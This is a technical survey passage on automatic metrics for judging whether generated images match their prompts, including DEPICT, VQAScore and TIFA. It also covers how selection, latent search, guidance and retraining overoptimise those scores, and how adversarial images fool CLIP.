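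DEPICT, the metric that Ramos and colleagues propose, has the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. It then scores how well the two answers agree. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to one, the agreement is

a = p_image · p_text + (1 − p_image)(1 − p_text)

This is the chance that the two answers would match if the program drew each one at random from its probabilities. For "Are there cars?", p_text might be 0.02. The empty street then scores 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.95, and the busy street scores 0.05. DEPICT itself reads the probability of "no" directly from the model, so any probability the model assigns to other words lowers the score.

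The prompt doesn't settle every question. If someone asks whether the street is in daylight, p_text might be 0.55. DEPICT weights each question by the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" given the prompt, which is w = |2p_text − 1| when the two sum to one. The daylight question gets a weight of 0.10, and the question about cars gets 0.96. The last step averages the result with VQAScore, which Ramos and colleagues call the holistic score:

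S_questions = Σ w_k a_k / (Σ w_k + 0.001)

DEPICT = ½ · S_questions + ½ · VQAScore

DEPICT averages its questions arithmetically, so it also inherits the arithmetic mean's tolerance of a single failed requirement.

Ramos and colleagues tested negation on NegBench, which pairs each of 5,914 photographs with one correct caption and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. On Qwen3.5-27B, the fixed-yes rule was right 19.1% of the time and the agreement rule 88.3%. The full DEPICT score, which incorporates VQAScore, reached 86.9%. VQAScore alone reached 84.7%, because its single question contains the whole prompt, including the "no". Most of the improvement from 19.1% therefore comes from correcting errors caused by splitting the prompt.

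The 19.1% also depends on how Ramos and colleagues wrote the questions. They instructed the model to phrase every question positively, then applied the fixed-yes rule. For a question such as "Is the street free of cars?", the correct answer would have been "yes". But phrasing isn't the whole explanation, since DSG used its own questions and still scored only 34.7% overall and 10.7% where the correct caption was purely negative. When Ramos and colleagues copied DSG's fact-extraction method, it produced nothing to ask about for 47% of the purely negative captions.

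### Agreement with human ratings

To test a score, researchers usually have people rate how well pictures match their prompts, often from 1 to 5, and then compute the rank correlation between the ratings and the score. Spearman's correlation is 1 if both put the pictures in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

CLIPScore, the rescaled CLIP similarity, has done poorly on this measure for years. In 2023, Hu and colleagues reported 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.60 for TIFA. Cho and colleagues attribute CLIPScore's poor results partly to poor calibration, since a score of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic picture but high for pixel art.

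The broadest recent comparison is the one that Ramos and colleagues published in October 2026. Besides Winoground and NegBench, it uses three collections of rated pictures:

- GenAI-Bench has 9,600 picture-prompt pairs from 1,600 prompts, with ratings from 1 to 5.
- TIFA160 has 160 prompts with five pictures each, rated on the same scale.
- The RichHF test set has 955 pairs, scored for how badly picture and prompt disagree.

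The comparison runs the question-based scores on eleven vision-language models, or backbones. It also includes evaluators with further training, of which the strongest is DynEval. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, trained it on 250,000 examples of evaluations by a larger model, without human ratings. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

| Score | Backbone | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
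|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| DynEval-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

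DEPICT accounts for only 0.022 of the rise from 0.168 to 0.720 on GenAI-Bench (95% interval 0.016 to 0.028), because VQAScore already scores 0.698 on the same backbone. On TIFA160 and RichHF, DEPICT's lead over the best rival is small enough that the interval includes zero. Changing the backbone had a much larger effect, raising VQAScore from 0.553 to 0.698 on GenAI-Bench with the question unchanged.

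A newer backbone isn't always better, though. VQAScore's correlation on TIFA160 fell from 0.695 to 0.658 when Qwen3-VL-4B replaced CLIP-FlanT5. Qwen3.8-27B also did worse than the older Qwen3.5-27B with nearly every score.

Ramos and colleagues compared their own metric, DEPICT, with its rivals. Across 55 combinations of backbone and dataset, DEPICT beat the strongest rival 43 times, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. The researchers fixed the equal weighting of DEPICT's two halves in advance, and they report results on which it loses, including DynEval's clear lead on TIFA160. But they also chose the wording of the questions, and they tested Soft-TIFA with an arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean used in its released version.

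Other developers of metrics have also found that their own metric agrees best with people. The GenEval 2 abstract, as reproduced on Hugging Face, claims that Soft-TIFA agrees better with human judgement than whole-prompt judges such as VQAScore do. In the table above, which uses the arithmetic mean for Soft-TIFA, this holds on TIFA160 but not on the other two datasets. Negation explains part of the discrepancy. On GenAI-Bench prompts tagged as containing a negation, Soft-TIFA's correlation is 0.062, against 0.534 for VQAScore and 0.601 for DEPICT. On prompts that need none of the benchmark's advanced skills, such as negation, counting and comparison, Soft-TIFA nearly matches VQAScore (0.661 against 0.685).

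Correlations from different papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues reported 0.60 for TIFA's questions, but Cho and colleagues got only 0.352 with mPLUG, the type of vision-language model that Hu and colleagues recommend. Rounding the human ratings can also change the result. In *SANEval* (2026), four people rated each of 500 pictures, and the proposed metric's correlation with their average rating was 0.222 when the researchers rounded the average to a whole number and 0.104 when they didn't. Both are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relationship is to a straight line. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, puts the typical Spearman correlation between vision-language judges and people at 0.57 to 0.75, which it calls moderate.

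These tests also differ from steering. Ramos and colleagues pool pictures from all prompts, while a program that steers a generator compares pictures for one prompt at a time. A scorer that rates pictures for short prompts too highly would have a lower correlation in the pooled test but might still rank the right picture first for each prompt. Lin and colleagues ran a test closer to steering, with 100 prompts and two pictures for each. The picture that people preferred got the higher score 76% of the time with CLIPScore and 84% with VQAScore. That gap is much narrower than one would expect from the correlations, although 100 pairs are too few to measure it precisely.

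### Bad questions and wrong answers

A score made of separate questions is limited by the quality of those questions. Lin and colleagues give the example "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily". DSG turned part of this into "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't make clear which person is meant. The questions for a sentence with the moods swapped could be much the same, which would bring back the bag-of-words problem. In the running example, "Is something red?" and "Is there a cube?" would both get a "yes" for a blue cube beside a red sphere.

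Ramos and colleagues found that DSG's way of extracting facts produced identical questions for both captions in 12.9% of Winoground's caption pairs. A score that counts "yes" as the correct answer to every question can't tell those captions apart. When a language model wrote the questions directly from the full caption, only 0.5% of pairs had identical questions.

Some questions have no reliable answer. Cho and colleagues found that DSG generated questions from real users' prompts such as whether a picture was "8k" or a city "highly detailed", and that people disagreed about such details. On those prompts, their vision-language model, PaLI, gave pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 an average score of 89.7%, while people answering the same questions gave them 46.9%. Optimising for "highly detailed" would in effect mean optimising for whatever PaLI classifies as highly detailed.

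PaLI's answers matched people's 73.8% of the time overall. The rate was 83.6% for colour, 67.4% for counting and 13.7% for written text, where PaLI nearly always answered "yes" if the picture contained any lettering. Backbones have improved a lot since those 2023 results, but counting still seems harder than most things. On Qwen3.5-27B, DEPICT's correlation with people is 0.633 on GenAI-Bench's counting prompts and 0.733 on those about actions. Rare lettering is also still a problem. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, the developers of LongCat-Image, a 2025 generator, used text-recognition software to check rare Chinese characters because vision-language models often failed on them.

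A second model can catch some wrong answers. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports Soft-TIFA scores from both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. But both models answer the same questions, so neither score reflects a requirement that the questions leave out.

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in DEPICT's agreement rule. The same model answers once from the picture and once from the prompt, so a false assumption that affects both answers will look like agreement. The rule also doesn't remove plain errors of perception. For the correct caption "A bottle is not shown", the model inferred from the text that there should be no bottle, but gave a probability of about 0.7 that the photograph contained one. VQAScore made the same mistake, so averaging the two scores didn't help.

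### Whole prompts or separate questions

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of 2,400 pictures to compare twelve existing metrics, without proposing a new one. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods of that period, so they are well behind those from current generators. The best metric depended on the type of prompt. In the table, DA Score measures whether each object has its stated property, while ImageReward and HPS are preference reward models.

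| Type of prompt | CLIPScore | VQAScore | TIFA | DSG | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.599 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.388 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.701 | 0.423 | 0.628 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| 2D position | 0.369 | 0.533 | 0.311 | 0.328 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
| 3D position | 0.315 | 0.339 | 0.195 | 0.427 | DSG, 0.427 |
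| Non-spatial relations | 0.439 | 0.495 | 0.351 | 0.470 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Counting | 0.223 | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.469 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.638 | 0.519 | 0.411 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

CLIPScore's 0.369 for 2D position is surprisingly high, given that the score barely distinguishes left from right. This is probably because people also give low ratings to pictures with a missing object, and CLIP can detect that an object is missing.

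Whole-prompt scoring does best when the meaning depends on how the parts of a sentence fit together. Lin and colleagues compared several scores on Winoground's group test, using the same CLIP-FlanT5 model for each. VQAScore passed 46.0% of items, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. Stronger models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. On Qwen3.5-27B, VQAScore passes 75.5%, Soft-TIFA 64.8% and DSG 44.5%. DSG trails partly because it treats each answer as either right or wrong. On identical questions, using probabilities instead raised the pass rate from 48.5% to 64.8%.

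Scores that use separate questions do better on TIFA160 than those that give the whole prompt a single probability, and in Kasaei and colleagues' comparison the best of them also lead on counting, colour and 3D position. When a prompt is a list of separate requirements, a program can split it into questions with little loss, and each requirement gets its own answer instead of sharing one probability with the others.

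VQAScore and the separate questions make different mistakes, which is why DEPICT can gain from averaging them. The two methods rank 19% of GenAI-Bench image pairs differently. On those pairs, VQAScore is right 53% of the time, the separate questions 47% and the average 60%.

Ties make it hard to rank good pictures. Ramos and colleagues found that DSG gave a perfect 1.0 to between 31% and 41% of pictures. Using the model's answer probabilities helps, but only if they are not too close to 0 or 1. Letting Qwen3.5-27B reason before each answer pushed its probabilities towards those extremes. The reasoning raised DEPICT's Winoground group result from 74.5% to 80.0%, but on a 600-picture sample of GenAI-Bench the resulting ties reduced its correlation with human ratings from 0.727 to 0.677.

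Asking separate questions is also slower. VQAScore took 0.10 seconds to score one GenAI-Bench picture, while DEPICT took 0.49, mostly because the model has to write the questions. A program comparing many pictures for one prompt can write the questions once and reuse them, along with the answers from the text. Each further picture then needs about 6.5 runs of the model, given the benchmark's average of 5.5 questions, compared with one run for VQAScore.

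## Selecting and searching for high-scoring images

How much best-of-n helps depends on n, the number of pictures to choose from, and on how closely the score follows human ratings. Suppose scores and ratings are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A picture with score S then has the human rating

H = r S + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable, independent of S, that covers everything people notice and the scorer misses. Choosing the picture with the highest S does nothing to Z, which still averages zero, so

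expected gain = r · m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It is 0.85 for 3 draws, 1.485 for 9, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With nine pictures, a correlation of 0.20 gives a gain of 0.30 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.725 gives 1.08. These are roughly the correlations of CLIPScore and of the best question-answering scores in tests on rated pictures. Extra pictures are a poor substitute for a better scorer: with r = 0.20, it would take more than ten million of them to gain 1.08.

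### Correlation within one prompt

Selection depends on r within a single prompt, and published correlations are an unreliable guide to this because they mostly pool many prompts. Suppose half of the variation in both scores and ratings lies between prompts and half within them. The pooled correlation is then the average of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations. A scorer that distinguishes hard prompts from easy ones but can barely compare images for the same prompt might have a correlation of 0.9 between prompts and 0.1 within them. Its pooled correlation would be 0.5, as would that of a scorer with the two values reversed. Choosing the highest-scoring of nine images would raise the expected rating by 0.15 within-prompt standard deviations with the first scorer and 1.34 with the second.

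*GenAI-Bench* (2024), the paper on the rated collection of the same name, tested selection. For each of 800 prompts, the researchers generated nine images with DALL-E 3 and nine with Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL), then had three people rate every image from 1 to 5. A randomly chosen image averaged 4.03 for DALL-E 3 and 3.30 for SD-XL. The table shows how many rating points each selection method added.

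| Chosen by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human ratings themselves | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| VQAScore | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| DSG | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| PickScore | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ImageReward | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| HPSv2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| CLIPScore | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

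The top row gives the gain from choosing by the human ratings, which corresponds to r = 1. Under the normal model, dividing a scorer's gain by the gain in that row therefore gives the scorer's correlation with the ratings within a prompt. For VQAScore, this within-prompt correlation is between 0.36 and 0.40 in all four columns, while its pooled correlation in the same paper is 0.50. For PickScore, choosing among nine DALL-E 3 images, it is 0.10, compared with a pooled correlation of 0.35. The normal model is only approximate, because ratings can't go above 5 and DALL-E 3 already averages 4.51 on the simpler prompts.

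Pooled correlations can rank scorers in the wrong order. HPSv2 has a lower pooled correlation than CLIPScore (0.14 against 0.16), but selecting with HPSv2 gave better pictures from both generators. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, found the same pooled order, so the order is probably not due to chance in the sample.

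*GenAI-Bench* claims in its abstract that VQAScore is two to three times as effective as other scorers. That is about right for DALL-E 3, but on SD-XL, VQAScore's gain is only about one and a half times PickScore's with nine images and almost the same with three. CLIPScore's small loss with nine DALL-E 3 images could be due to chance. Ratings for the same prompt vary by about 0.4 points, so an average over 800 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.014.

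The researchers also examined cases where VQAScore differed from human judgments. VQAScore miscounted large groups of objects, missed small details and misinterpreted ambiguous prompts, for example by treating "two shoes" as two pairs. Misinterpreting the prompt affects every candidate image, so generating more candidates doesn't correct the error.

### When more candidates stop helping

If scores and ratings are jointly normal, adding more candidates always helps, though by less and less. This can fail if the scorer occasionally makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the scorer's error. They keep only the outputs with U above a threshold and study how the average V changes as the threshold rises without limit.

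If V and the error X are independent, the effect of selection depends on their tails, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls. If the error's tail is as light as a normal distribution's and V has no upper limit, the average V of the remaining outputs grows without limit as selection gets stricter. If the error has a heavy tail, which falls more slowly than any exponential, and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V returns to what it was before selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

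A very high score can come from high value, a large error, or some of both. If value and error are normally distributed with equal variance, each most likely contributes half of a high score. If the error is heavy-tailed, a high score is far more likely to come from a huge error alone than from a moderately large error combined with high value.

A simple example shows how the gain can rise and then fall. Suppose a scorer is perfect except for one picture in a thousand, where a flaw adds an enormous amount to the score. The size of this amount varies so much that the picture with the largest flaw always wins. The expected gain is then the chance that no candidate has a flaw, multiplied by the usual gain:

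gain = 0.999ⁿ · m_n

This is 1.47 standard deviations for 9 pictures, 2.27 for 100, 1.19 for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. A test with only nine pictures would not show the fall at larger numbers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two language reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score text. The scores of 16,000 generated answers looked roughly normal, and those of 30,000 random strings were light-tailed for one model and ambiguous for the other. When they searched directly for high-scoring strings, the best one they found had only a moderately high score and was so improbable that a language model would gain very little from producing it. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be a problem for these two models, but the result may not carry over to image scorers. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but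 a few pictures with errors far outside the usual range are enough to cause the same problem in practice.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is the weaker one, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If images reach the highest scores through oversaturated colours, the error is largest where quality is poor, and strong selection can do harm even when the error has light tails.

### Scaling laws from language models

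The best measurements of such harm come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human raters, and the researchers optimised against an imperfect proxy for it. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model, which is the average of

ln( probability under the optimised model / probability under the original )

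over the optimised model's outputs. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise the result, the gold score first rises with the square root of the divergence and later falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted formula for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

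where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times further out. In terms of KL divergence, a developer who goes about 7.4 times past the best point has lost the entire gain. The 2024 study found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

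Best-of-n has a simple KL divergence when no two outputs tie. The highest of n draws has a percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.31 for n = 9 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. This can't be compared directly with the divergence from reinforcement learning. The 2022 study found that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. It also tried a common safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence during reinforcement learning, and found no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence.

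Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on the proxy's training data. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. Only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt. The gain of any method with a divergence of at most K is then at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

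The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so at most they can support choosing the best of those 2pM. The data limit is 3.9σ if pM is 1,000 and 5.4σ if pM is a million, so a thousand times more data raises the limit by only 38%.

The theory fits their experiments well. They used a language model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard and trained much smaller proxies on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores, for both best-of-n and another optimisation method. The theory applies most naturally to preference reward models such as PickScore, which are trained on comparisons, whereas CLIP was trained on captions.

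### Latent search in FuseDream

In FuseDream, Liu and colleagues search for the latent code ξ that maximises the CLIP similarity s(T, g(ξ)) between the prompt T and the generated picture g(ξ). The plain version of this search raised the "cat" score of a dog picture without producing a cat.

The version that did produce a cat maximises AugCLIP, the average score over randomly altered copies of the picture:

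s_Aug(T, I) = E[ s(T, I′) ]

Each copy I′ has a random change of colour, position or size, or a random patch missing. CLIP's training images showed objects in many colours and positions, so a recognisable cat still scores well in most copies, but a pattern that raises the score only when every pixel is in exactly the right place does not.

Even with AugCLIP, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the score although much better pictures exist elsewhere. FuseDream therefore starts from many codes:

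1. The program draws 10,000 random codes and scores their pictures with AugCLIP.
2. It keeps the best k codes, where k is 5 or 10 in the main experiments.
3. It writes the solution as a weighted sum, ξ = Σ wᵢ ξᵢ, with every weight starting at 1/k.
4. It makes 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the weights and the codes together.

The first two steps are best-of-n selection with a large n. Changing a weight moves the combined code a long way in a single update, which helps the search leave a poor local maximum. Generating one small picture takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, and more than half of that time is spent scoring the 10,000 starting codes.

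Liu and colleagues tested the result on 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. For each picture, a model had to pick out the true caption from 99 unrelated ones. The table shows the success rates of CLIP and of a separate caption-retrieval model that had no role in the search.

| Pictures | CLIP | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 83% | 69% |
| BigSleep | 92% | 29% |
| FuseDream, k = 10 | 98% | 66% |

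Both systems' images score higher than real photographs on CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its caption. On the separate model, FuseDream scores slightly below the photographs and BigSleep far below them. The two systems differ by 7 points on CLIP, which they optimised, but by 37 points on the separate model, so CLIP did not detect most of the difference between them. The separate model is also an imperfect measure, because some older generators that trained against it score higher on it than real photographs do.

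### Why tiny changes can add up

A common version of CLIP takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. For a small change δ to a picture x, the score is approximately linear:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢ δᵢ

where gᵢ is the score's sensitivity to the i-th number. Suppose that changing any one number by a single brightness level out of 256 moves the score up or down by just one millionth. If every change has the direction that raises the score, the total is 150,528 millionths, or 0.15. This is about the difference between CLIP's score for a famous painting with its own title and with the title of another painting. A person would hardly see a change of one brightness level.

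Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, typically adding up to √150,528 millionths, or about 0.0004. That is 388 times smaller than the total when every change pushes the score in the same direction. A scorer can barely respond to ordinary noise and still be very sensitive to a search that uses its gradient. Best-of-n is much safer in this respect because its candidates vary without regard to the gradient.

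The linear formula is only reliable for small changes, but the effect also occurs in practice. When Liu and colleagues used a search to slightly change the pixels of an ordinary photograph, the CLIP score rose a lot while the picture looked almost the same. AugCLIP resisted the same search. With averaging, a change has to raise the score of most altered copies, and each copy has its own gradient. If the fragile parts of these gradients are unrelated, averaging 50 copies shrinks them about sevenfold, while the parts that correspond to a visible cat largely remain.

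### One picture that fits many captions

A search can also find a single picture that scores highly for many prompts. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP's scores for ten famous paintings with its scores for one picture that a person would not recognise as anything. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, while the unrecognisable picture scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles.

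The effect extended to captions the search had not targeted. A picture made to match 25 ImageNet categories also outscored 87% of the real photographs in each of the other 975 categories, on average. Newer scorers of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, had the same weakness.

Geometry makes this less surprising. If ten caption vectors are at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each one, which is as high as the scores of the real paintings. If the captions have a cosine of 0.25 with one another, the figure rises to 0.57. Real pictures don't normally have vectors like this, because CLIP's picture vectors lie in a separate region from its text vectors. The distance between the two regions is called the modality gap.

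Freiberger and colleagues tested the connection by shifting the two sets of vectors towards each other. After the shift, an existing fooling picture outscored 3.2% of photographs, down from 99.9%. However, a new picture made for the shifted model still outscored 63%, so the defence is only partial. This implies that a very high CLIP score should arouse suspicion in image generation, especially if it exceeds the scores of real pictures that match the text.

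### Searching the starting noise

The same kind of search can adjust the starting noise of a diffusion or flow model. Following a gradient back to that noise is difficult, because the signal has to pass through every denoising step and may vanish or explode on the way. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, avoid this by using generators that make a picture in a single step. They maximise the sum of several scores,

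R(G(ε, p), p) = Σ Rᵢ(G(ε, p), p)

over the noise ε, where G is the generator and p the prompt. They limit the size of each score's gradient so that no single scorer dominates, and add a term that keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise. Such a term matters because random noise is very regular in high dimensions. With 16,384 values, for instance, its length is nearly always between 126 and 130, and a generator has no training on noise much longer or shorter than that.

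Kasaei and colleagues first looked at gradient search and best-of-n separately, using ImageReward as the scorer. In their examples, gradient search left a blue book out of one picture and a mouse out of another, and drew the wrong number of shrimp in a third. Best-of-n also left out requested objects, sometimes because no candidate contained them. CARINOX combines the two by refining several random starts and keeping the best result.

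On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about properties, positions and counts, this search raised the average scores of three generators from 0.39 to 0.57, 0.41 to 0.57 and 0.35 to 0.58. The average gain is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly half the original score, though the abstract describes it as about 19%. The benchmark is scored automatically, so if its metrics share errors with the scorers used in the search, some of the improvement may come from those errors.

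### Guidance while the picture forms

A program can also use the score during denoising, without calculating gradients. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, denoise several pictures at once. At chosen steps, the network predicts the clean picture x̂ᵢ that each noisy one would lead to, and the scorer picks the best prediction, x̂_best. The program then adds

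(x̂_best − x̂ᵢ) / σ²

to the denoising direction of every other picture, where σ is the current noise level. This pulls all of them towards the best prediction. The timing has to be right, because early predictions are too noisy to score reliably and late in the process the layout is already settled.

The experiments used ImageReward to guide the search, and used CLIP similarity and GenEval, which checks objects and their properties, only to evaluate the results. The table gives averages over four pictures per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022.

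| Method | ImageReward (scorer) | CLIP (judge) | GenEval (judge) | Seconds for four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 7.1 |
| Best four of five | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.453 | 8.8 |
| Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 58.4 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 | 32.9 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.478 | 13.4 |
| Best-of-N guidance | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 | 8.1 |

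Universal guidance and DATE follow the scorer's gradient, while LiDAR uses sample pictures generated in advance. Universal guidance raised ImageReward considerably, but both judges rated its pictures below those made without guidance. This looks like reward hacking, although the judges are programs, not people. DATE and LiDAR reached only slightly higher ImageReward scores, and their GenEval results improved. The size of the increase in ImageReward is therefore weak evidence of whether the pictures got better. Discarding the worst of five pictures did better on GenEval than either gradient method and took much less time.

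Best-of-N guidance improved all three measures, but its advantage is less clear when the user needs only one picture. Kim and colleagues report that guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with plain best-of-N and a related method. A third of those comparisons used ImageReward, which all the methods were optimising. On GenEval, guidance came first in 6 of 12 comparisons, including only 1 of the 6 with SD-XL, the stronger of the two generators. In one SD-XL test with four candidates, guidance raised ImageReward from 1.140 to 1.149 while GenEval fell from 0.613 to 0.606.

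Plain selection held up better on GenEval. With FLUX.1-dev, a larger generator from 2024, increasing the number of candidates from two to four raised the selected picture's score from 0.671 to 0.696. Adding guidance to the four candidates raised it only to 0.700.

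## Retraining a generator from a text description

Searching for a good latent code improves one picture at a time. Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, changed the generator itself, using two short phrases and no pictures of the target. Given "Photo" and "Sketch", their method turns a generator of photographic faces into a generator of sketched ones in a few minutes, and every latent code then gives a sketch. They worked mainly with StyleGAN2, a GAN in which a small mapping network converts the latent code into a vector w that controls each layer of the network that draws the picture. Like BigGAN, StyleGAN2 takes no text, so its only information about sketches comes from CLIP.

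### Why similarity to the target text fails

The obvious objective is to make every output similar to the target text. Gal and colleagues call this the global loss:

L_global = 1 − cos( E_I(G(w)), E_T(target) )

where G is the generator, and E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. Training with this loss gave no meaningful results in any of the domains they tried.

A generator with trainable weights, unlike a fixed one, can learn to add faint pixel patterns that raise the image's measured similarity to the text description without changing the subject shown.

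The other problem is mode collapse, in which a generator returns nearly the same picture whatever the latent code. This can minimize the loss even if no pattern can fool CLIP. Suppose no picture is closer to the target text than x*. The average loss over all latent codes can't be lower than the loss of x*, and a generator that returns x* for every code reaches that minimum. A varied generator can equal it only if all its pictures tie with x*. Gal and colleagues plotted the CLIP vectors of generated pictures during training and saw adversarial pictures first, then a contraction of all the pictures into one small region.

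### The directional loss

Their replacement compares changes instead of positions. The program makes two copies of the generator, freezes one and trains the other. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a latent code and gives the same w to both copies.
2. The frozen copy returns a picture from the source domain, such as a dog. The trainable copy returns its current version of that picture.
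3. The program computes the change between the two pictures and the change between the two phrases:

   ΔI = E_I(G_train(w)) − E_I(G_frozen(w))

   ΔT = E_T(target) − E_T(source)

4. It updates the trainable copy to reduce

   L_direction = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

The loss is 0 if the picture changes in the same direction as the text, and 1 if the two changes are at right angles. Gal and colleagues claim that this penalizes a generator that turns every dog into the same cat, because the changes would start from different places and end at one point, so they couldn't all be parallel to ΔT. They also claim that adversarial solutions should be harder to reach, because the generator has to fool CLIP on an endless supply of different pictures.

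A two-dimensional example tests both claims. Let the text "dog" have the vector (−1, 0) and "cat" the vector (1, 0), and let two dog pictures lie at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The trained generator could turn them into two cats, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), or both into a single cat at (1, 0).

| Result | Global loss | Directional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two different cats | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same cat twice | 0 | 0.11 |

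The global loss is lower for the repeated cat and the directional loss is lower for the varied pair, so the first claim holds here. But the directional loss penalises collapse only slightly, by an amount that depends on how much the dogs differed. In this example the penalty is 1 − cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between a dog picture and the text "dog". If the dogs lie at (−0.98, 0.2) and (−0.98, −0.2), the penalty is only 0.005. Losing variety that is small compared with the distance from dogs to cats therefore increases the directional loss very little.

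The second claim is weaker. Suppose the generator alters some pixels of the first dog so that CLIP places the picture at (0.6, 0.8), although it still shows a dog. Its directional loss is zero, as it is for the real cat. The directional loss is stricter than the global loss about imprecise patterns. A pattern that moves the vector three times as far sideways as along ΔT has a directional loss of 0.68, even if it lowers the global loss. The main obstacle to such patterns is still the number of pictures that one set of weights has to alter correctly, but a pattern that shifted most pictures in the same way would overcome it.

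In this example, if all vectors have length 1, each dog reaches zero loss at only one point, its mirror image across the plane perpendicular to ΔT. Mirroring preserves the angles between the pictures' vectors, so a generator with zero loss on every code would keep all of its original variety.

### Choosing which layers to train

Texture changes, such as photograph to sketch, need little training, and the generator usually makes the change before it degrades. Shape changes need longer training, which destabilises the network. Gal and colleagues therefore restrict how much of the network can change, and always freeze the mapping network and the layers that convert features into colours.

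For the rest, the program chooses which layers to train anew at each step. It draws eight codes, gives each layer its own copy of each code, and adjusts the copies to reduce the global loss while the weights stay fixed. It then selects the k layers whose copies changed most and trains only those for one step on the directional loss. The reasoning is that changing the codes while the weights stay fixed tends to keep the picture realistic, so the selected layers are probably the ones that can make the change realistically.

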